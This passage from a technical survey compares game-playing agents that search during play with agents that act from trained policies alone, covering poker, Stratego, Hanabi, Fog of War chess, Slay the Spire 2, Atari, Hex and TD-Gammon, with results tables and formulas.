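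Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports Pluribus's result, which was statistically significant at the 95% level. Each of its opponents had won at least $1 million in tournaments, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one server, at a cost of about $144 at cloud prices. The 2023 blog post *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, which shares the paper's title, says that Pluribus took about 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself, roughly half as long as professionals take.

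### The same blueprint with and without search

The professionals never played against the blueprints alone, so their matches can't show what search contributed. But the developers also tested Libratus and Modicum, with and without search, against other programs. The two opponents in the table, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, compute nothing during play. Baby Tartanian8 won the Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2016, and Slumbot won it in 2018.

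| Program and opponent | Blueprint alone (mbb per hand) | With search (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus against Baby Tartanian8 | −8 ± 15 | 63 ± 28 |
| Modicum against Baby Tartanian8 | −57 ± 13 | 6 ± 5 |
| Modicum against Slumbot | −11 ± 8 | 11 ± 9 |

Search improved results by 71, 63 and 22 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Two of the three gains exceed the margin that professionals consider sizable. A simpler search, which assumed that both players would follow the blueprint beyond the depth limit, brought Modicum's result against Baby Tartanian8 to −10 ± 8 mbb per hand. Most of the gain in that match therefore did not depend on letting the opponent adapt beyond that limit.

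Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in smaller games. Brown and Sandholm used versions of hold'em that end after two or three betting rounds and varied the number of buckets in the final round of the blueprint. The table gives exploitability in mbb per hand, and lower is better.

| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, large version | 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 49.3 |
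| Two rounds, large version | 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Two rounds, large version | 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 9.8 |
| Three rounds | 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 116.8 |
| Three rounds | 2,000 | 465.1 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Three rounds | 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Safe solving made the strategy four to six times less exploitable in every case. Unsafe solving often did about as well, but in one case it made a good blueprint almost ten times worse, as the coin-toss example would suggest.

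Search in chess looks further ahead than the network's initial evaluation. A poker blueprint already covers the game to its end, so solving a subgame in these tests adds detail instead, by treating separately the hands that the blueprint had grouped together.

Subgame solving can also handle bets that the blueprint didn't include. In a test where the opponent could make such a bet, rounding it to a size in the blueprint left the strategy exploitable for 1,465 mbb per hand, while safe nested solving reduced this to 119. The full Libratus gained little from this ability against Baby Tartanian8, since it had already won by 59 ± 28 mbb per hand when it considered only the bet sizes its opponent used. The ability helps mainly against opponents that look for bet sizes missing from the blueprint.

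### How much larger a blueprint would have to be

Noam Brown has argued that a poker program without search would have to be vastly larger to match one that searches. Imbue (2023) quotes him comparing this to language models, where researchers were scaling up training while the computation spent on each answer stayed fixed.

The exploitability table allows a rough estimate of the factor. In the three-round game, increasing the buckets from 200 to 20,000 roughly halved the blueprint's exploitability, from 684.6 to 345.5. Safe solving with the 200-bucket blueprint reached 116.8. If every tenfold increase in buckets kept reducing exploitability by the same proportion, the blueprint alone would need

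$$10^{\,2\,\times\,\frac{\log(684.6/116.8)}{\log(684.6/345.5)}} \approx 150{,}000$$

times as many buckets to match this. That comes to about 30 million. The final round has only 55 million distinct situations, so the searchless program would be close to giving each its own entry.

But the same comparison gives a factor of only about 100 in the two-round game, where the 30,000-bucket blueprint without search was already less exploitable than the 200-bucket blueprint with search. The larger factor also depends on a trend that can't continue, because with 55 million buckets there would be no card abstraction left to cause any loss.

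With search, Modicum narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8 in the full game. Its blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. Search thus made up for using roughly 2,900 times less computation before play, although the programs also differed in other ways.

These results are all for tables that group hands into buckets. A network can apply what it learns about one hand to similar hands without treating them as identical, so it might need a much smaller increase in size to replace search. The factor of 150,000 does not apply to games in general. In Hex, replacing a 64-node search took only about 34 times more training.

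### Whether poker requires search

Some forms of poker don't require search. Two-player limit hold'em, where bets have fixed sizes, has about 10¹³ decision points, and researchers essentially solved it in 2015 by computing a strategy for the whole game in advance. Libratus also played the early rounds of no-limit hold'em mostly from its blueprint, because its developers expected little improvement from real-time solving there.

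The full no-limit game is difficult because of its size. Claudico, a program that relied mainly on abstraction, lost to professionals by 91 mbb per hand in 2015. Two years later, a modified version of Libratus's blueprint played about as well as Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, scoring 18 ± 21 mbb per hand against it. Nobody tested that version against people.

Brown and other researchers introduced Deep CFR in 2018. It avoids the tables by training neural networks to approximate the regrets that CFR would otherwise store, so it needs no hand-made buckets. They measured its exploitability in a reduced form of limit hold'em and tested it in matches of the full limit game, so these results don't show how well it plays no-limit.

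AlphaHoldem, from 2022, is a more direct challenge to the need for search during play. It learned two-player no-limit hold'em through self-play and chooses each action with one pass through a network. Its developers reported wins over Slumbot and a reimplementation of DeepStack. These results are good evidence that a network can compete without search against strong programs, some of which use it.

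These match results don't show that AlphaHoldem is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, only ties on average with a player who always chooses rock, even though that player is trivial to beat. Similarly, the poker programs Slumbot and Act1 were about equal in direct play, but both were highly exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues tested them with local best response, a method that uses a program's action probabilities to look for profitable replies. With the settings that worked best against each program, it won 4,020 mbb per hand against Slumbot and 3,302 against Act1, several times what a player loses by folding every hand.

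The same method lost to DeepStack by at least 383 mbb per hand in every setting tested. But its search for profitable replies is limited, so DeepStack may have weaknesses that the method can't find. The Go program KataGo also seemed almost unbeatable until researchers trained an adversary that beat it.

Another result suggests that the most important part of search was handling exact bet sizes without rounding. Moravčík and colleagues tested a strategy that kept every hand separate but included only a few bet sizes. Their method for exploiting it couldn't beat it with those bet sizes, but won 2,403 mbb per hand when it used others. A network that takes the exact bet as input needs no rounding, so it could in principle avoid this weakness without search.

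Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes OpenAI Five's PPO, also look more promising than they once did. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph and colleagues compared them with methods designed for hidden information, including some based on CFR. The specialised methods did not produce less exploitable strategies. But the games were small enough to measure exploitability exactly, which makes them far smaller than no-limit hold'em.

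The evidence therefore does not establish that expert-level poker requires search during play. Programs built on coarse tables needed search to beat top professionals in 2017 and 2019, but no comparable match has shown whether a network could do so without it. A fairer test would run the same no-limit poker network with and without subgame solving, and train a separate adversary against each version.

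## Stratego and other hidden-information games: policies with and without search

Stratego, a board game between two armies, has far more hidden information than Texas hold'em, where each player has only two hidden cards. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the players then take turns moving one piece. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it battles an enemy piece. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag.

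The poker programs kept a probability for every hand that each player could hold, and hold'em has 1,326 possible hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible piece arrangements in Stratego at over 10³³, far too many to list. Stratego also lacks poker's betting rounds, which divide a hand into parts small enough to solve. A game often lasts hundreds of moves, and a bluff in the opening may still matter near the end.

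### DeepNash

DeepMind (2022) left search out altogether. Its agent, DeepNash, learned Stratego through model-free self-play. AlphaStar's league used frozen opponents to stop self-play from going round in circles. DeepNash's method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, uses a reference policy instead:

1. Change the reward so that straying from the reference policy costs something. If a player takes action a and the opponent takes b, the player's new reward is

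$$r' = r-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi'(b)}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

2. Train by self-play on the changed game until the policies settle.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference and start again.

Here r is the game's own reward, π and π′ are the two players' policies, and η sets the strength of the penalty. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose η is 0.2 and the reference plays rock a third of the time. A player that now plays rock 60% of the time has 0.2 × log 1.8, or about 0.12, subtracted from its reward whenever it plays rock. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's reward, so the changed game is still zero-sum. As the rounds continue, the reference moves closer to the policy, the penalty shrinks, and the policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game.

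During play, hand-written code corrects the output of DeepNash's network by removing moves with very low probabilities and fixing some other known mistakes. Even rare blunders matter in a long game, because a network with a 0.5% chance of blundering on each of 200 moves will blunder at least once in 63% of games. DeepNash still counts as searchless because these corrections don't explore any continuations.

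DeepNash beat the best earlier Stratego programs, which had barely reached amateur level. On Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, it ranked in the top three for 2022 and for all time. DeepMind describes its play as very hard to exploit, based on theory and match results rather than an exact measurement. Sokota and colleagues write that human players remained superior to it.

### Strategy fusion

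Determinized search avoids listing every possible arrangement of the hidden pieces. It guesses one arrangement, searches the resulting game as if both players could see everything, repeats this for many guesses, and averages the results. Its main flaw, strategy fusion, appears even when only two arrangements are possible.

Suppose an opponent has two unmoved pieces left, A and B. One is the Flag and the other is a Bomb that would destroy the attacker, and both arrangements are equally likely. The player can advance now and attack one of them next turn, winning if that piece is the Flag and losing if it is the Bomb. Or the player can wait for reinforcements, which leads to a win 70% of the time whichever piece is the Flag.

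| | Flag is A | Flag is B | Average in the search | Real chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance, then attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Wait | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the first world, the search finds that advancing and attacking A wins. In the second, it finds that advancing and attacking B wins. It therefore rates the advance as a certain win, although the player won't know which piece to attack. With w for the hidden world, b for the later move and u for the result, and no new information arriving in between, the error is

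$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\max_b u(a,b,w)\bigr]}_{\text{determinized search}}\;\ge\;\underbrace{\max_b \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[u(a,b,w)\bigr]}_{\text{available to the player}}$$

On the left side, b can depend on w. Sampling more worlds only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The same error makes scouting look worthless, since every sampled world is already fully visible. A policy that has learned from experience to wait here would play better without this search.

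### A policy against a fair search

In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) compared a small policy to determinized search in Gin Rummy, a card game in which players collect runs and sets. They graded every agent against the same rule-based expert, which never took part in training games but did help choose which saved version of the policy to keep. The fair search dealt the unseen cards at random before every rollout (a simulated continuation of the game), while the oracle search saw the opponent's real cards.

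| Player | Rollouts per move | Wins against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | None | 34.2% ± 2.1 |
| Fair search | 10 | 10% |
| Fair search | 30 | 17% |
| Fair search | 60 | 21% |
| Fair search | 120 | 26% |
| Oracle search | 10 | 41% |
| Oracle search | 120 | 85% |

The policy also won 69% of its games against the fair search with 60 rollouts. It has 243,000 parameters and takes 0.0003 seconds per move, compared with one to two seconds for that search. The researchers didn't report games between the policy and the oracle search, so the comparison between them relies on the expert.

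Kelidari and colleagues blame strategy fusion for the fair search's weakness. Another cause may be that the search deals the hidden cards at random, ignoring what the opponent's discards reveal. The search also had no learned network to guide it, and it was still improving at 120 rollouts. The result therefore shows that a trained policy can beat a crude search, but it doesn't show whether adding search would improve the policy.

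The gap between 26% and 85% reflects more than the value of the hidden cards, since seeing them also removes strategy fusion. When the researchers trained a policy with the opponent's hand as an extra input, it won 24.7% of games against the expert, compared with 25.5% for a policy trained the same way without that input. Either the small network couldn't learn to use the information or the training rewarded using it too little.

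### Searching with a policy in Hanabi

A search can avoid strategy fusion by playing out each sampled world with a policy that receives only the information a real player would have. In the two-world example, such a policy can't attack A in one world and B in the other unless it can tell the worlds apart, so the playouts give the advance its true value of 50%.

SPARTA, which Adam Lerer and colleagues published in 2020, does this for Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. SPARTA starts from a blueprint, here a fixed policy that all players share. In its simplest form, one player searches on each of its turns:

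1. It works out which hands it could hold if its partners have followed the blueprint so far.
2. It samples from those hands and tries each action, with everyone following the blueprint for the rest of the game.
3. It plays the action with the best average result, or the blueprint's action if no other is clearly better.

Search is difficult in Hanabi because an unusual hint may mislead a partner who expects hints to follow the blueprint. The playouts account for this because the simulated partners respond as the real ones would. If the playout averages are accurate and the partners follow the blueprint, the search can't lower the team's expected score. If two players searched independently, each could draw false conclusions from the other's moves, so Lerer and colleagues also designed a version in which players can reproduce one another's searches.

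### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues applied a related idea to Stratego. Their agent, Ataraxos, has one network that arranges its pieces and another that outputs a policy and a value for moves. Both networks learn from scratch through self-play. Like DeepNash, Ataraxos uses a penalty to keep training from cycling, but it adjusts the penalty and the size of the policy updates together. Both are large early in training, when fast progress matters, and small later, when a strong penalty would distort the policy.

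A third network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play supplies the correct answers, because the training program knows where every piece is. This network replaces the impossible list of 10³³ arrangements with a way to sample likely ones. Before each move, Ataraxos then searches:

1. The belief network generates several complete arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. In each arrangement, the program tries candidate moves, continues with the policy network and estimates the value of the positions it reaches.
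3. It treats these values as if they came from self-play, makes one more training-style update to the policy for this decision only, and chooses a move from the result.

The last step differs from SPARTA's, which takes the action with the best average. That works in a cooperative game, but a Stratego opponent could learn to predict a player that always did so, so the update shifts probability towards good moves while keeping the policy random.

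Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. This 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. He earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

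Twenty games against one person is a small sample, but the margin is too large to put down to luck. The match doesn't show how much of Ataraxos's strength came from search, because Niemeijer faced the complete system. Comparing Ataraxos with DeepNash doesn't show this either, because their training methods also differ. The drop in cost must come largely from training, since Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train and the earlier effort used millions of dollars' worth of computation. A fast simulator running on graphics processors explains part of the saving.

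The same design also worked in other games. In Barrage Stratego, which gives each player eight pieces, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked humans. In Hanabi, its versions for two to five players all set new records, and the two-player version used about a hundredth as much computation as the previous record-holder.

Training alone may also be enough for expert play in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy using plain policy-gradient self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing. Training took seven days on four GPUs. The agent apparently acts directly from its policy, without search. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and led all ten weekly rankings during two months on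 the public ladder.

### Obscuro

Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, succeeded with the opposite approach, using heavy search and no training of its own. In this variant, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes the program.

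Exact calculation helps in chess even when part of the board is hidden, so search is attractive. But the search methods used in poker start from every possibility the players can't jointly rule out, including what one player thinks the other thinks. In two-player hold'em, there are at most 1.6 million such combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, there can be 10¹⁸ such positions, although one player usually considers no more than a million possible.

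Obscuro stores every position consistent with its observations and samples a few hundred of them each turn. It adds these to the game tree from its previous move, then repeatedly computes an approximate equilibrium for the tree and expands the most relevant parts. To keep the tree small, it drops a position if its observations imply that the opponent can tell Obscuro has ruled that position out. Unlike safe subgame solving in poker, this shortcut has no general guarantee, because a dropped position could still affect the best strategy.

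Obscuro uses Stockfish 14 to evaluate the positions at the leaves of its search tree as if both players could see the whole board. After searching, it chooses at random among at most three moves, and often plays only the most probable one. In a 1,000-game test, it scored 70.2% against a version that randomised more freely. DeepNash also removes unlikely moves, which presumably helps for the same reason.

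Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program and won 97 of 100 games against people of varied strength. It beat the top-ranked player 16–4 in August 2024. Longer searches made it stronger, but with diminishing returns.

| Thinking time per move | Score against the version with half the time | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 second | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
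| 1 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 seconds | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

Altogether, 256 times more thinking time adds about 240 points, the same as Obscuro's margin over the top human.

Zhang and Sandholm say this demonstrates "the power of search alone", which slightly overstates the result because Stockfish's evaluation is itself a trained network. When they weakened the program by replacing that evaluation with a simple count of material and visible squares, the full version scored 81.9% against it, a difference of about 260 Elo points. The weakened version still scored 55% against the best earlier program, so the new search clearly matters. None of these opponents was a policy trained to play Fog of War chess without search, but the success of search-free policies in Stratego suggests that one could be strong.

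### AlphaDefect

The clearest measurement of what search adds to a trained policy in these games comes from Slay the Spire 2, a single-player game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through about 50 floors of a tower. The order of the draw pile and the upcoming encounters are hidden. Because there is no opponent to mislead, the player does not need to randomise.

In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of six characters with PPO, the method used to train OpenAI Five. They tested each network at the highest standard difficulty, first with "greedy" play, which always takes the network's most probable action, and then with search in selected fights, using the same random seeds for both tests.

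| Character | Search | Greedy wins | Wins with search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Rollouts, last two boss fights | 76.7% | 80.3% | 3.6 |
| Regent | Rollouts, last two boss fights | 74.1% | 77.2% | 3.1 |
| Silent | Rollouts, last two boss fights | 71.3% | 74.0% | 2.7 |
| Fool | Tree, all boss and elite fights | 62.2% | 68.0% | 5.8 |
| Ironclad | Tree, all boss and elite fights | 67.9% | 73.1% | 5.2 |
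| Necrobinder | Tree, all boss and elite fights | 63.1% | 67.6% | 4.5 |

Search prevented 9% to 16% of the losses. The researchers had used some of these seeds to choose networks or settings, but the gains were similar on new seeds, at 2.4 to 5.6 points for the three characters they retested. Human players of all levels succeeded in 11–20% of the runs they uploaded to a community website.

Both searches run only when the network's top action has a probability below 90%. The rollout search compares up to four actions in the same sampled worlds. After each action, the network makes 12 more decisions from visible information, and its value output scores the result. The program replaces the top action only if another scores more than two standard errors higher.

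The tree search runs 32 simulations and uses value estimates without rollouts. It prefers an action a to the greedy action g only if

$$Q(a)-Q(g)>0.06\,\log\frac{\pi(g)}{\pi(a)}$$

where Q is the estimated future reward and π is the policy. If the policy gives g 60% and a 20%, a must be better by about 0.07, on a scale where a won run earns about 7. An action that the policy considers very unlikely needs a larger advantage. Like SPARTA's rule, these thresholds stop a noisy search from overruling a good policy too easily.

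A search can also use hidden information by mistake. An early version of the tree search had access to the real rewards after a fight because the program failed to resample them. Fixing this changed the Fool's win rate by only 0.4 points, but a similar error could be mistaken for skill in a game where such rewards mattered more.

In late positions, raising the number of search simulations from 32 to 128 or 256 left the win rate about the same, and giving the search the actual future outcomes added only 2.8 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network's value estimates are the main limit. Their other experiment is consistent with this. They took 241 positions from before the final two fights in runs that the Defect had lost, and drew new random outcomes. The network won both fights from 41% of these positions without search and from 46% with it. A solver that was given the outcomes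 in advance, and had up to two minutes per fight, won both from 79%. No fair player could match that without the same information, but the solver also calculated whole fights instead of relying on a value network after a few decisions.

Search also did little to help weak agents. In one independent test on an earlier version of the game, Spire Mentor ran 8,000 simulations for every combat decision and won about 9% of its runs. The testers' own searchless policies won about 8%. AlphaDefect's networks won at least 62% without search. The versions differ, but a gap this large must come mostly from better training.

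## Search in the training of agents that play without it

AlphaDefect's networks learned without search, but many other agents that play without search learned from a program that uses it. Such agents can get their skill from four sources, and some combine them.

A program that searches can label positions with good moves or values, which a network then learns to reproduce. Stockfish labeled the training positions for the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. Ten years earlier, *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search Planning* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) used a slow search to train fast networks for Atari games.

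Search can also run throughout self-play, as in AlphaGo Zero. Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed a similar method, expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017).

Human games contain planning too, because the players looked ahead. AlphaStar's training began with such games, and Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3, a family of chess networks, to predict people's moves. The largest network predicts 57.1% of moves without search, compared with 55.9% for an earlier system that used search and had over four times as many parameters. Maia-3 learned from blitz games, which leave players little time to plan, so slower games might have taught it more.

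Finally, an agent can learn by trial and error without any search, as OpenAI Five and DeepNash did. An early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how it worked.

| Agent | What it learned from | Search per training position |
|---|---|---|
| 270M chess transformer | Stockfish's values for moves in positions from human games | 50 ms per legal move, about 1.4 s in total |
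| Atari networks of 2014 | Moves or values from MCTS | 10,000 simulations in most games |
| Expert iteration in Hex | Visit counts from MCTS | 10,000 simulations |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play with search | 1,600 simulations |
| MuZero | Self-play with search | 800 simulations in board games, 50 in Atari |
| Chessformer | Games that Leela played against itself with search | 600 nodes |
| Jones's Hex agents | Self-play with search | 64 nodes |
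| Maia-3 | Human games | None by a program |
| AlphaStar | Human games, then trial and error | None by a program |
| TD-Gammon 1.0, OpenAI Five, DeepNash | Self-play without search | None |
| DRC, GT Sophy, Swift | Trial and error | None |

### The price of the labels

Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the chess transformer's 15.3 billion labels:

$$15.3\times10^{9}\times 0.05\text{ s} = 7.65\times10^{8}\text{ s}\approx 8{,}854\text{ days}$$

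Ruoss and colleagues give 8,864 days for a single thread, presumably calculated from the unrounded number of labels. A thousand threads would finish in about nine days.

Chessformer's training games used a search of 600 nodes per move. Monroe and colleagues measured about 20,000 simulations a second for an older Leela network on a powerful GPU. At that speed, 600 nodes take 0.03 seconds, and searching as many positions as ChessBench contains, about 530 million, would take 184 days on one GPU. This doesn't mean Leela's search takes less computation, because a GPU does far more arithmetic per second than a single processor thread.

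According to Monroe and colleagues, generating games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero-style training. They avoided this step by reusing games from a Leela training run of April 2024. The resulting Chessformer became stronger than the network that had generated the games. They also found that it made almost no difference whether a convolutional network or a Chessformer had guided the search, which suggests that the strength of the search matters more than the design of the network inside it.

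As with extra training in Hex, the labelling is done once and benefits every later game. Suppose the chess transformer replaces an engine that thinks for 1.44 seconds per move, the average time Stockfish spent on each labelled position. If we ignore the time the network takes to train and run, the time saved matches the labelling time after 530 million moves, one for each labelled position, or about 13 million games at 40 moves each. The real figure is higher, since training and running the network also take computation, and the network is 412 Elo points weaker than the engine it copied. Publishing the labels lets others reuse them, as Mészáros and colleagues did when they trained their own chess network on ChessBench.

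### Expert iteration

The expert in expert iteration is a tree search, and a network called the apprentice learns to copy it. Anthony and colleagues tested the method on 9×9 Hex, repeating four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself without search, and the program takes one position from each game.
2. The expert runs a search in each of these positions.
3. A new apprentice learns to reproduce the share of visits that each move received.
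4. The expert adds the new apprentice to its selection rule, which makes the next round of searches stronger.

AlphaGo Zero differs in step 1, where both sides search during self-play and the program keeps every position.

In step 4, the apprentice's probability for a move, π̂(a), adds a bonus to the move's ordinary search score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\text{UCT}(a)+100\,\frac{\hat\pi(a)}{n(a)+1}$$

UCT is a standard selection rule that uses no network, and n(a) is the number of visits so far. If the apprentice gives a move a probability of 0.5, the move's bonus starts at 50 and shrinks to 0.5 after 99 visits. The apprentice's probabilities therefore determine which moves are searched first, and the search's own results gradually become the main influence.

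Anthony and colleagues also compared two training targets, the move that the search chose and the share of visits that it gave each move. If two moves receive 5,100 and 4,900 visits, the first target treats the second move as wrong, while the visit shares show that the moves are almost equally good. Networks trained on the two targets predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger.

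The first expert was plain MCTS with random playouts and no network. After learning from 400,000 of its searches, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. A network can therefore match the search it learned from, at least when that search is weak. The first expert was weak, since the same search with the apprentice added beat it in 97% of games. Later apprentices without search comfortably outperformed earlier experts with it.

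The researchers then compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that learns only from the results of games. Expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner, and its five training runs varied little. The researchers suggest that search prevents the network from adapting too closely to its current opponent by considering several replies to each move.

The comparison favours expert iteration in one respect, because Anthony and colleagues measured training time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the random playouts. Adding the network doubled the search time, so playouts and other work outside the network took up about half of it. Both methods also started from the apprentice that had already learned from MCTS, so the experiment shows that search improved a trained Hex network faster than REINFORCE did, but not whether REINFORCE could have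 reached the same level from random play.

### A slow search for fast Atari games

Guo and colleagues trained networks to copy a search that was too slow for real-time play. Their Monte Carlo tree search took seconds to choose an action, while Atari games run at 60 frames per second. A network could choose in about a ten-thousandth of a second. For each of seven games, they used the search to play 800 times, which took a few days on a multicore computer, and then trained a network to predict the search's actions.

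The researchers trained a second network on a different set of positions. The search played only the first 200 games. The partly trained network then played three more batches of 200, and the search labelled every position the network reached with the action it would have chosen itself. The researchers retrained the network after each batch.

The table gives average scores. DQN is an earlier DeepMind network that learned from rewards without search. Every agent took a random action 5% of the time.

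| Game | DQN | Network trained on the search's games | Network also trained on its own games | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

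The two networks trained to copy the search beat DQN in every game except Pong, where both approaches were nearly perfect, but they scored lower than the search itself. In Space Invaders, they reached less than a third of its score. A third network, trained on the search's action-values, did much worse than these two in several games. In chess, by contrast, action-values worked best, but they also supplied about thirty times as many labels.

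### What a network cannot copy from a search

A search chooses a move on the assumption that good moves will follow. Suppose it finds a sacrifice that wins if White then plays three precise moves, while a quiet alternative has an expected score of 0.70. For a player who will search again on every move, the sacrifice has an expected score of 1. A network that finds each precise move 80% of the time will complete the line with probability 0.8³, or 51%. If any mistake loses the game, the network should play the quiet move, but its training data labels the sacrifice as the best move.

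Let Q^σ(s,a) be the expected result of playing move a in position s and following strategy σ afterwards. Copying teaches the network the move on the left, although it needs the one on the right:

$$\arg\max_a Q^{\text{search}}(s,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\arg\max_a Q^{\text{network}}(s,a)$$

The gap can be large in real positions. Stockfish's label for a forced mate in five is a 100% chance of winning, but Chessformer preserved the mate to the end in only 58% of the cases that Miłosz and colleagues tested. (Missing a mate doesn't always lose the win.)

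The network's own mistakes also lead it into positions it has rarely trained on. If it makes a serious error on 1% of its moves, it will make at least one such error in a third of 40-move games. The positions that follow are rare in games played by a strong search, so the network is likely to go wrong again.

Guo and colleagues' second network was meant to solve this problem, and with the same number of training games it scored clearly higher in four of the seven games. Doubling the number of training games for Enduro raised its score by 69 points, compared with 23 for the network that learned only from the search's own play. Anthony and colleagues' first apprentice also gained 120 Elo points when they added positions from its own games, although part of that gain must come from having four times as much data.

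Training on the network's own positions doesn't solve the problem of the sacrifice, because the labels still come from a player that can search. Self-play without search addresses both problems, because each move is judged by the result the network itself can achieve after playing it. When Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer further this way, it gained only about 17 points. Either the mismatch barely weakens Chessformer, or 2,000 training steps were too few to correct it.

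A network can also learn the weaknesses of the search it is trained on. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface. This takes longer than the 300 steps that Guo and colleagues' search looked ahead, so the search did not choose moves in order to save divers, and the network learned the same behavior.

Their search also used information that the network lacked. It read the full state of the game from the emulator, so it could predict events that look random on the screen. An action that is right only because of such knowledge is a poor example for a network whose only input is the last four frames.

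### TD-Gammon

None of these mismatches arises when an agent learns from its own play without search. TD-Gammon did this in the early 1990s. For each roll of the dice, its network evaluated the position after every legal move, and the program played the best one. After each move, training adjusted the network's parameters w by

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

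Here Y is the network's estimate of the result, α sets the size of the adjustment, and the gradient ∇Y shows how each parameter affects an estimate. If the estimate rises from one position to the next, the earlier position was probably better than the network estimated, so training raises the estimate for that position. λ controls how much of the correction applies to older positions. With λ at 0.7, a position three moves further back receives 34% of the full correction. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

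After training on 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. TD-Gammon, which also received those features as input, was much stronger than any previous program.

| Version | Search in play | Opponents | Games | Net result in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
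| 1.0 | None | Three leading players | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 | Two plies | Leading players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | Two plies | Bill Robertie, a former world champion | 40 | −1 |

Version 2.0 had also trained for much longer, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from search, though search probably helped. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, thought the program judged complicated positions better than he did and was weaker in technical ones, where a person can calculate the right play. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to remove many of its endgame errors.

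He also explains why backgammon suits learning by trial and error. The dice lead self-play into varied positions and help games end even when both sides play at random, so the network always receives a result to learn from. A small change in position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. In chess, moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss, which makes the value of a position harder to learn.

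### Whether training needs search

Expert play doesn't always require search in training. OpenAI Five beat the world champions without it, and DeepNash reached the top three on the Stratego platform where it played. Agents trained without search may still rely on human help. OpenAI Five had rewards designed by people who knew Dota, and TD-Gammon had hand-designed features. AlphaStar also trained without search, but it learned from human games and was weaker than a bot for beginners without them.

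The case for search in training is stronger in games that reward exact calculation. All the strong searchless networks for chess and full-size Go described above learned from moves that a program or a person had worked out. Muesli is the closest to an exception. It looked only one step ahead in training and still played 9×9 Go well, though not as well as an agent with deep search. These results, along with the Hex comparison and the MuZero experiments, suggest that search makes training in such games much more efficient, but they don't show that search is necessary.

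One reason for the efficiency is that trial and error can reinforce only the moves an agent tries. After self-play without search, Chessformer corrected about 41% of its wrong choices where it had originally given the right move a probability above 30%, but only 4% where that probability had been between 5% and 15%. Search depends less on the probabilities the network initially assigns. Anthony and colleagues used a search that tries every legal move in the current position at least once, so it can find a good move that the network would almost never have played.
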